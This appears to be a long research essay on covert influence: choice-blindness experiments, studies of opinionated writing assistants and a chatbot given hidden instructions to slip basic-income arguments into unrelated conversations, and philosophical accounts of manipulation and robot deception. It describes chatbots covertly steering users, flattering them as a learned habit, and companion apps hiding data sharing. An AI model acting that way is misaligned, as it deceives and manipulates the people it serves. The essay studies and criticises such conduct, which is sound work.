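Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

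People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting everything they said in interviews afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. They explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the ones they had. Some of their reasons could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone shown a solemn woman praised her smile. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

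Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observe in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that psychologists constantly cite Nisbett and Wilson's paper, yet no research programme had continued its work. Choice blindness offers a way to continue it, because researchers can use it to identify a particular person giving a reason that cannot be right. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them would otherwise have chosen differently.

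In an earlier version with 18 people, Johansson and colleagues tracked their eyes and found that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. They noticed only 37% of the switches, so they did not miss the rest simply by failing to look. However, the task gave them little reason to memorise the faces, and the researchers have no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if their task had been to look for them. The experiment therefore shows how little people monitor a choice when they expect no trick, as when they ask a chatbot for a book.

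People may also have noticed and been too polite to say so. The interviewers asked them increasingly direct questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who recalled something like it pick out the photographs that might have been switched. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that these interviews confirmed the effect was real. Many people were surprised or even disbelieving to learn of the trick. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% had just said they would notice such a switch.

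How often people fail to notice that their choice has been switched depends on what they are choosing. In *Witnesses' blindness for their own facial recognition decisions*, two experimenters posing as tourists talked to 71 pedestrians, who then tried to identify them from photographs. When the experimenters swapped the photograph a pedestrian had picked for another, 40.8% failed to notice, a much lower rate than in the original experiment. The similarity of the faces affected how often people noticed, which it had not done in the original experiment.

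Swapping a photograph is different from making an argument, and nobody in these studies had to change an important belief. But defending an answer may help lead people to adopt it. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which researchers altered some of people's answers to a questionnaire and later gave them a memory test. When people had missed an alteration, their later answer moved in its direction 68% of the time, whereas only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Part of the gap may arise because people are more likely to miss changes to answers they were unsure of, and those answers are less stable anyway.

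### Writing with a slanted assistant

Someone using a writing assistant could make all three mistakes, because the assistant's suggestions become part of the user's own text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without the assistant. The others saw suggested continuations whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

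People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for its side in their posts. They wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and accepted only 11.5% whole, so they did not simply let it write for them. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

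| | Assistant agreed with the user | Assistant disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the suggestions balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking | 34% | about 20% |

People noticed the slant more often when it clashed with their own views, as the account of epistemic vigilance predicts. However, to avoid committing people to a position, Jakesch and colleagues asked only after the task what they had thought before it, and found that the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some of the people whom the assistant appeared to agree with may therefore have disagreed with it at the start.

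Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that in the first, an assistant that favoured standardised testing in schools moved users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its words moved towards its position. In the second, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while the control group's did not change.

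Most users called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in people's views. The warning may not have helped because users still had to work out which thoughts came from the assistant.

### Could the users have had good reasons?

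An unnoticed influence is not necessarily a bad one. An assistant might remind a user that social media lets her grandmother see the family every day. If she had overlooked this, she can reasonably think slightly better of social media. She may later forget where the thought came from and wrongly say that the assistant had no effect on her, but her opinion still rests on a good reason.

This probably explains some of the shift, but not all of it. Dolan reports that in the first of the newer experiments, reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone changed people's opinions less than writing with the assistant did. Writing itself may therefore have contributed. Users might infer what they think from what they have just written, adjust their opinion to match it, or have the assistant's points fresh in mind when they answer the survey. Williams-Ceci says the experiments cannot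 distinguish between these explanations.

A user may weigh each suggestion sensibly and still end up with a one-sided selection. She could not allow for the arguments she never saw unless she knew the selection was slanted.

### Why people think others are easier to sway

Many people accept that a message could influence others but not that it influenced them. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect. Any one person may be right, but if nearly everyone in a group thinks they were swayed less than the rest, many of them must be wrong.

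Nisbett and Wilson noticed that when researchers explained an experiment to the people who had taken part, participants typically found the explanation interesting and said that many people probably did reason that way, but that they themselves had not. In one experiment, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Those who had first swallowed a dummy pill, which they were told would cause palpitations and trembling, tolerated four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had thought anything like this. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that his participants responded to explanations in the same way.

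Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests a reason. People can judge what is likely to sway others by asking what generally sways people. When they consider themselves, they may also search their memory for the moment they were swayed, find nothing, and take this as evidence that they were not. These interviews were informal, however, and the pattern is not universal. Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. When the researchers described their experiments to outsiders, the outsiders predicted that other witnesses would make no difference to anyone, including themselves. People seem to attribute an influence to anyone, even others, only if they find it plausible.

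### Measuring a change without asking about it

Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring opinions before and after exposure and comparing the change with that in a control group. Suppose 1,000 people rate a policy from 0 to 100. A month later, half of them, chosen at random, write about it with a slanted assistant, the rest write alone, and everyone rates it again. If the average rating rises from 50 to 56 in the assistant group and from 50 to 52 in the other, the assistant's average effect is about 4 points. This estimate does not depend on whether users believe the assistant influenced them.

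The control group is necessary because opinions also change for other reasons. Wolfe and Williams selected students with firm views, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. In their first experiment, even students who read a text supporting their own view became 0.42 points less extreme. Those who read an opposing text moved by 1.79 points, so the choice of text made a difference of about 1.4 points. With large, randomly assigned groups, researchers can skip the first measurement, as Jakesch and colleagues did, because the groups should start with similar average opinions.

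This method still relies on people to report what they think now, and behaviour can change when reported feelings do not. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, false feedback about their heartbeat led people who feared snakes to go closer to a boa constrictor, but they did not report feeling less afraid. Asking for an opinion in advance can also make people stick to it or guess what the study is about, which is a reason to ask weeks earlier and among other questions.

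Comparing groups also cannot show how the assistant affected any one person. A woman whose rating rose from 50 to 60 with the assistant might have moved just as far without it. An average effect of 4 points could mean that everyone moved by 4, that one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest did not move, or that many people moved up and some moved down.

The figures from Jakesch and colleagues do not show how many users were wrong about whether an assistant had influenced them. The assistant that favoured social media raised the share of people who thought social media good for society by 10 percentage points, while between 20% and 34% of users said that an assistant had inspired or changed their thinking. More people may have reported an influence than changed their answer, but many others could have shifted a little without changing theirs, so the percentages cannot be compared directly.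 It would be more informative to check whether the views of people who denied any influence had shifted as much as the views of those who admitted it.

Researchers can learn more about individuals when a task can be repeated many times. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. With that many judgements, researchers could estimate how much a particular person tends to follow the AI, but they can't have someone repeatedly form an opinion of their sister under controlled conditions.

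In January, the man who talks to Nora could write down what he thinks of his sister, then read the note in March. That would keep him from misremembering his old opinion, but he still would not know whether Nora or his sister had changed it.

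## Whether covert persuasion works in everyday chatbot use

A company could try to influence its users' politics by adding a paragraph of hidden instructions to its chatbot. Laboratory results suggest that this might work well, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed strangers' opinions more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. But those strangers had agreed to discuss a political issue, while everyday users may not bring up politics at all. The effect could also be stronger in everyday use, because people may trust a chatbot they have used for weeks more than one they use once in a survey, and it has many chances to repeat its message.

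Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a working chatbot of their own, which had web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For four weeks participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly. In August 2026 the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

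- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. People with no view got a side at random.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but after eight weeks they had one conversation, as part of a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

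The chatbot had hidden instructions to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. Someone who asked for help with a monthly budget might read, after the advice, that a basic income would protect people who lose their jobs. Velez and colleagues chose this issue because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work. Participants could talk about any subject and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

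| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income, when it came up | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in "trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
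| Rise in "felt biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The effect of the hidden instructions is only just distinguishable from zero. The shift in support for $1,500 a month could be zero, since plausible values range from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7. Weekly surveys found no detectable effect at any point in the eight weeks and no sign that the influence was growing.

### How many people heard the argument

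The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and added suggested questions about money to the home page. By the end, 40% of the group had still never seen basic income mentioned, although the researchers had picked an issue that could come up in many conversations.

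An average over the whole group therefore includes many people who received no argument from the chatbot. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had read at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions could have changed the minds of only those additional 51 people in every 100, an average shift of 0.034 SD across the whole group implies an average shift of 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, among those 51.

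This calculation depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that nobody would have read the argument from the ordinary chatbot but missed it from the instructed one. This is safe, because the ordinary chatbot made a matching argument to fewer than 1% of its users. The second is that the instructions changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is less safe, because some replies mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. If those replies also persuaded people, the calculation divides the whole shift among too few people, and the true effect per person is even smaller than 0.07 SD.

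### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

Hidden persuasion moved the group about a tenth as far as open conversation did, and limited exposure explains only part of that gap. The hidden persuasion reached about half the group. If those people had moved as far as people who had the open conversation, the group average would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18 SD, which is five times what the researchers found. The people it reached therefore moved only about a fifth as far, on average, as people in the open conversation.

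Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who heard more arguments changed their minds more. They fed each participant's conversations from before the eight weeks to the instructed chatbot to estimate how often it would find a chance to persuade that person. The third of participants with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations during the eight weeks, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, yet they were no more persuaded. This is evidence against a large effect per conversation, but it can't rule out a small one, because the margin of error on the comparison was as big as the average effect.

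The models could persuade people in an open conversation about basic income. In a separate test, a single conversation moved opinion by 0.56 SD with one of the two models that ran the chatbot and by 0.82 SD with the other. A couple of sentences at the end of budgeting advice is a much weaker message than a conversation about the policy, and the chatbot often weakened it further. When arguing against basic income, it tended to acknowledge the benefits before expressing doubt. The hidden instructions moved supporters of basic income by only 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057 SD, whereas the open conversation moved supporters more than opponents.

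Timing probably explains some of the gap too. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, but days or weeks might have passed since a hidden argument. The hidden instructions had an effect of 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening within the previous week. This pattern is only suggestive, because these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about and the chatbot didn't use most openings. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small, which means nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have lasted.

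### What users sensed

People whose chatbot had hidden instructions agreed slightly more that it was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD on each question. These differences were only just statistically significant.

The researchers did not ask anyone to say where the bias was, so the ratings do not measure detection as this report defines it. The two groups' average answers about bias differed by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. This difference could arise if 12 people in every 100 answered one point higher, perhaps moving from "somewhat disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree", and the rest did not change their answers, even if none of those 12 caught the chatbot doing anything. It could also arise if four people in 100 saw exactly what was happening and raised their answers by three points.

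The ratings would be little help in identifying who had been targeted. If you picked one person from the hidden-persuasion group and one from the ordinary group, the first would have the stronger impression of bias only about 53% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell-shaped curve. People differ in how suspicious they are of any chatbot, and those differences are much larger than the effect of the instructions. They largely cancel out when averaged over two groups of about a thousand people, so the researchers could detect an effect that a single user could not.

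Velez and colleagues argue, on thin evidence, that a company would risk driving users away by covertly trying to persuade them. Participants who used the persuasive chatbot said they were less willing to continue, but they trusted it as much as the ordinary group trusted theirs and sent about as many messages. They were also paid to use it, so their message counts are a poor test of whether paying customers would leave.

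### A hidden slant on a topic people were discussing

During the four weeks before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. For the rest, it had instructions to give both sides.

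People given the one-sided chatbot ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. The most persistent change was in a belief about evidence. Eight weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

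The chatbot also concealed its aim in this test, so secrecy cannot explain why the basic-income arguments were so weak. An undisclosed slant had about five times as large an effect when people were already discussing the subject. The researchers did not preregister this test, and people may change their minds more easily on one issue than the other. Still, the result suggests that a company could influence people more by slanting answers to their questions than by slipping its own subject into other conversations.

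### What the small effect says about the risk

Two commentators had predicted something like this result. In September, Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is much harder. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to read long, dense messages and tend to trust the source.

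Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. The most direct evidence comes from a campaign that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three people in every thousand contacted. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because polls miss for many reasons, the advertisements might have prevented a worse defeat, and people don't converse with advertisements as they do with chatbots.

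Covert persuasion is also hard to detect by looking for scandals, since it works best when nobody notices it. As Tadepalli notes, the foreign influence operations that OpenAI has exposed mostly failed to find an audience, but those may have been the clumsy ones. A randomised experiment can detect influence that leaves no visible trace, so the result from Velez and colleagues is more informative than an absence of scandals.

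Simon and Tadepalli mainly discuss persuaders who have to win an audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, but its users are talking about something else. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that real-world effects look much smaller than laboratory ones, but gives weight to the secret experiment on r/changemyview. AI accounts in that experiment ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Their readers were not paid participants, but they had asked for arguments against their own opinions, so the accounts had no trouble getting attention or raising the subject.

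Velez and colleagues list limits to their own study that point in both directions. Some of them mean that it may overstate what a company could achieve:

- Opinions on basic income should be easier to move than opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate.
- Payments and suggested questions gave the chatbot more openings than it would normally get.

In other ways, the study may understate the danger. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and added them to an existing model, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand, and the consent form had told them that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on guard.

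A less restrained company would raise politics more often or argue harder, and more users would probably notice. The experiment tested only one level of restraint, so it cannot show how much influence a company could gain before enough users became suspicious to harm it. Velez and colleagues also warn that even effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election.

### When people ask for the advice

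How far the result applies outside politics depends on who raises the subject. People seldom ask chatbots about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week of late September, 0.51% of American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, and that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data from April and May and found that politics made up about half a percent of conversations, about the same as home furnishing. Of the political conversations, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, a much smaller share than for other subjects.

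The comparison with home furnishing shows why the rarity of relevant conversations protects shoppers less than voters. A company that wants to shift national opinion has to reach people who never mention the issue, whereas a sofa maker needs only the people who are buying sofas, and they ask the chatbot what to choose. They may have no favourite for it to argue against, and if they buy straight away, it doesn't matter that the influence would have faded in a month. The sponsored-book experiment, in which a persuading chatbot nearly tripled the share of people choosing promoted titles, met all of these conditions.

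People do not always act on the advice they ask for. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. This may be weak evidence about steering, since advice that raises some people's donations and lowers others' can leave the average unchanged. The study does show that rating an adviser as convincing is not the same as acting differently because of it.

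Some voters also use chatbots much as shoppers do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian, Robert Siebelink, who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidate best matched his values. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported on other voters doing this in October. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

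The 0.034 SD figure from the basic-income experiment is a poor guide to how far a hidden slant could move the vote of someone who asks a chatbot which judge to choose. That person has raised the subject themselves, may know nothing about either candidate and may fill in the ballot within minutes.

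## Whether influence must be hidden or intended to count as manipulation

If someone secretly designs a chatbot to favour one candidate for judge, most people would say that it manipulates the voter who asks it for advice. Philosophers disagree about what makes this manipulation. The slant is hidden and intended, but a father may manipulate his daughter by making her feel guilty without hiding anything, and a chatbot can learn to flatter people without anyone intending it to.

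The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, groups most definitions of manipulation by whether they treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. No definition has won general agreement, and some philosophers doubt that one is possible.

Three cases help to compare the definitions:

- A chatbot recommends a sea thriller and clearly labels it as sponsored.
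- A chatbot flatters its user because people gave flattering answers higher ratings during its training.
- A novelist has a ship's doctor recommend seawater because the plot needs the crew to fall ill.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily notice if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. This definition fits the bookshop chatbot that concealed its aim. It also separates manipulation from threats and honest arguments, which work only if the other person understands them.

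Manipulators who hide nothing are the hardest cases for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know what he is doing. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes that intention clear.

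Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and the customer sees through it, the definition implies that the salesman has not manipulated him, even though he did the same thing he does to everyone else. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining the manipulators. This objection is weaker than the guilt-trip example, because one can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed, just as a liar can fail to deceive.

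### Bypassing reason

On a second view, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to think a decision through. Subliminal advertising would be the perfect example if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making them buy a drink. But few real tactics bypass thought so completely. Janice, for example, thinks a good deal about her trip before she cancels it.

A looser version, which counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, is too broad. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes to seem attractive without prompting any reflection, yet few people would accuse him of manipulation. Todd suggests this is partly because people who agree to a date know such tactics are normal.

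The view also misses people who use good arguments cynically. In an example adapted from Moti Gorin, a politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it only to get elected. If this is manipulation, as Gorin and Klenk think, it works through the voters' reasoning.

### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something less relevant to the decision. What counts is the manipulator's own view of these ideals, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistake is not manipulating anyone. Shakespeare's Iago fits this definition well because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted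 jealousy. The definition can also cover a chatbot that says only true things, if its operator wants the faults of rival books to get more attention than they deserve.

Peer pressure is harder to explain as trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a student who hates drinking but joins in because he needs his cheap room in a fraternity house. Nobody has tricked him, and he may be right that he would lose the room if he refused.

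Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms. A companion app that pleads with its user to stay is similar. Iago, however, can mislead Othello without pressuring him, and most supporters of this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

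Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain why the same word covers both. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure makes people give in against their own better judgement. The student is a problem for this account too, because he has made no mistake if the room really is worth a few unpleasant evenings to him.

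### Carelessness

Klenk looks at how the manipulator chooses a method. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

1. They aim to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for doing so.

Klenk's account counts Janice's father, the car salesman and the cynical politician as manipulators. The politician did give reasons, but she would have used empty slogans if they had won more votes. Klenk compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk from someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A manipulator doesn't have to want to mislead anyone, so the account can include people who sulk or charm without thinking about what they are doing.

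The weakness of Klenk's account is that it covers too much. The man wearing cologne seems to meet both conditions, as does a parent who distracts a toddler to get a coat on. Klenk accepts that manipulation is often harmless and treats the word as morally neutral, but people normally use it as a criticism. On this account, they would need a further argument to show that anything was wrong. The account also makes manipulation hard for an observer to identify. Two companies could put up identical posters listing a medicine's real benefits, one because the list informs patients and the other only because the list increases sales, and only the second would be acting manipulatively.

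### How the accounts judge the three cases

| Account | Labelled thriller | Learned flattery | Novelist's false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Possibly, if the method of steering stays hidden | Yes, if the user does not notice it | Possibly, since readers do not notice what they absorb |
| Bypassing reason | Not on the strict version | Only on the loose version | Only on the loose version |
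| Trickery | Yes, if the seller wants to distort the buyer's judgement | No, unless the developer wants that | No, because the author does not aim to be believed |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Carelessness | Yes, if the seller cares only whether the method works | Yes, if the developer's aim of winning approval counts | Not for the belief, but possibly for the suspense |

A label shows the buyer who paid, but not how the chatbot describes the other books. Putting the sponsored book first can still be manipulation, even though a seller might argue that some book has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded train, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to push a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

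On these accounts, the novelist is the least likely to count as a manipulator, which seems right even though readers may end up with a false and even dangerous belief. Most of the accounts exclude the novelist because making readers believe the doctor was never the aim. The hidden-influence account needs a similar condition. Its supporters can add one because, as Klenk reads them, they claim only that manipulation must be hidden, not that all hidden influence is manipulation. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) mention that artists who set out to affect their audience may be manipulators, though nobody blames them.

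The accounts disagree most about the flattering chatbot, because perhaps nobody intended the flattery. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that philosophers have proposed. One is that a manipulator must be able to have intentions, which would probably exclude a program. The other is that the manipulator must have a particular intention, such as to give someone faulty beliefs, which would exclude a developer who only wanted satisfied users.

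Influence may not have to be hidden or intended to count as manipulation. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but it seems natural to call the presents manipulative. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want something from a person and be reckless about how one gets it. A chatbot developer who wants high ratings and never checks whether flattery is producing them comes close to this description.

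The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several ways to treat an algorithm that tries out different designs and keeps whatever holds people's attention. One could say that manipulation never needs an intention, that the algorithm does not manipulate because it has no intentions, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The last answer is useful in practice because it identifies someone who could have acted differently and allows the judgement to change once the developer learns what the program is doing.

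The disagreements may be impossible to settle. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees without all sharing one feature. In Cohen's view, they are united by the fact that it makes sense to picture the manipulator as operating a person like a machine. For many purposes, it may be more useful to ask what a chatbot is doing to people than whether to call it manipulation.

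### Can a program deceive without intending to?

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on the person deceived and argue that robots can create false beliefs whether or not anyone intends it. If deception requires an intention to mislead, however, a program without intentions cannot deceive anyone.

Taken alone, that would make every misunderstanding a deception. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, adds a condition about purpose. On this definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates what people normally expect of such signals, and this serves some further end that belongs to the robot or to a third party. Danaher divides such deception into three kinds, which also fit a companion app like Nora:

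- **External state deception** concerns the outside world. Nora might tell a healthy user that he needs a treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or inner state that the program lacks. Nora might write that it missed him.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals something the program really has or does. Nora might promise to keep a secret while the app passes it to advertisers.

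Danaher thinks the second kind is usually not deception. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so people judge whether a partner loves them by how the partner behaves. If a robot behaved consistently and completely as if it cared, Danaher argues, people would be justified in treating the care as genuine. His argument is about evidence and leaves open what the robot feels.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a partner. A language model trained on human writing can produce affectionate sentences because people write them, so such sentences are poor evidence of affection. Some of Nora's claims, such as her childhood by a lake, are also false whatever the program may feel.

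Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it a form of betrayal. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. People normally take averted eyes as a sign of privacy, so the person is misled into thinking they aren't being watched. A chatbot that gives friendly advice while concealing a sponsor's instructions is similar. Danaher recommends asking whose purposes the signals serve, and compares the situation to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome man whose letters someone else has written.

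Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, examines milder cases, which he calls banal deception. It is ordinary, useful to the user and seldom recognised as deception. Designers build it in on purpose, leaving people room to imagine a personality behind a voice or a text. People say goodnight to voice assistants that they know do not sleep. Natale does not think these people are naive, because going along with the illusion makes the device easier and more pleasant to use.

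Natale anticipates the objection that a concept of deception this broad includes nearly everything, even perspective in painting. He replies that deception comes in degrees and that its consequences matter more than whether it is present. A companion chatbot's charm, for example, may be harmless until the company uses its customers' affection to influence their politics. His reply seems reasonable, but it means that calling the charm deceptive is not enough to show that anything is wrong with it.

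### Chatbots as shared fictions

Users who know what they are talking to may be playing make-believe. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions of talking machines with stage magic, whose audience comes to see a trick. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that people pretend a chatbot has a life of its own, including things it does while they are away, and that this pretence can strengthen or calm their real emotions.

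People's behaviour gives this some support. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* reports Roberts's observation that users have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and do not worry that it is bored without them. Someone who believed that Nora was a person would be unlikely to delete her so calmly. On this view, Nora's childhood is fiction, like that of a character in a novel, rather than a lie.

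But people can be misled by something they know is fiction. Readers who knew they were reading a story later repeated its errors as facts, so knowing that Nora is invented does not guarantee that the man will discount what she tells him. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) likewise argues that the make-believe view helps explain how people use chatbots but does not resolve the ethical concerns.

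Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, because nobody intends to communicate anything by them, and that they have meaning only within the make-believe. People can still learn about the world from them, much as they do from a scientific instrument. Mallory's version of the view helps to explain the danger, because if people can gain real knowledge through the make-believe, they can also pick up real errors.

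The game also has limits that users may not notice. The man may be pretending when he asks about Nora's day, but not when he takes Nora's advice about his sister. He has not agreed to a hidden sponsor as part of the story, because he does not know there is one. He may also stop pretending without realising it. Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, treats such relationships as possible self-deception. The man has no false belief while he only pretends that Nora likes him, but he acquires one if he lets himself be persuaded of it.

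### What is wrong with covert influence

The simplest answer is that it harms people, as when a chatbot steers someone towards an expensive product they do not need. But people can object even when they have lost little, as some of the bookshop's customers seem to have done when they learned of its hidden arrangement.

Many philosophers say that manipulation damages autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Sarah Buss replies that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that people might not want to give up all manipulation, since romance involves a good deal of it. But someone with false information is less able to achieve what they choose to do. For example, a voter who wants a lenient judge may choose a harsh one because of a slanted answer.

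Manipulation can also help someone keep to a decision. Suppose a woman who has resolved to leave an abusive partner begins to waver, and a friend plays on her guilt to keep her from going back. The friend may have acted rightly overall, but an honest way of helping would have been better. One explanation is that the friend treated her like a machine to operate. In Claudia Mills's account, a manipulator chooses reasons for their effect and will use a bad one if it works.

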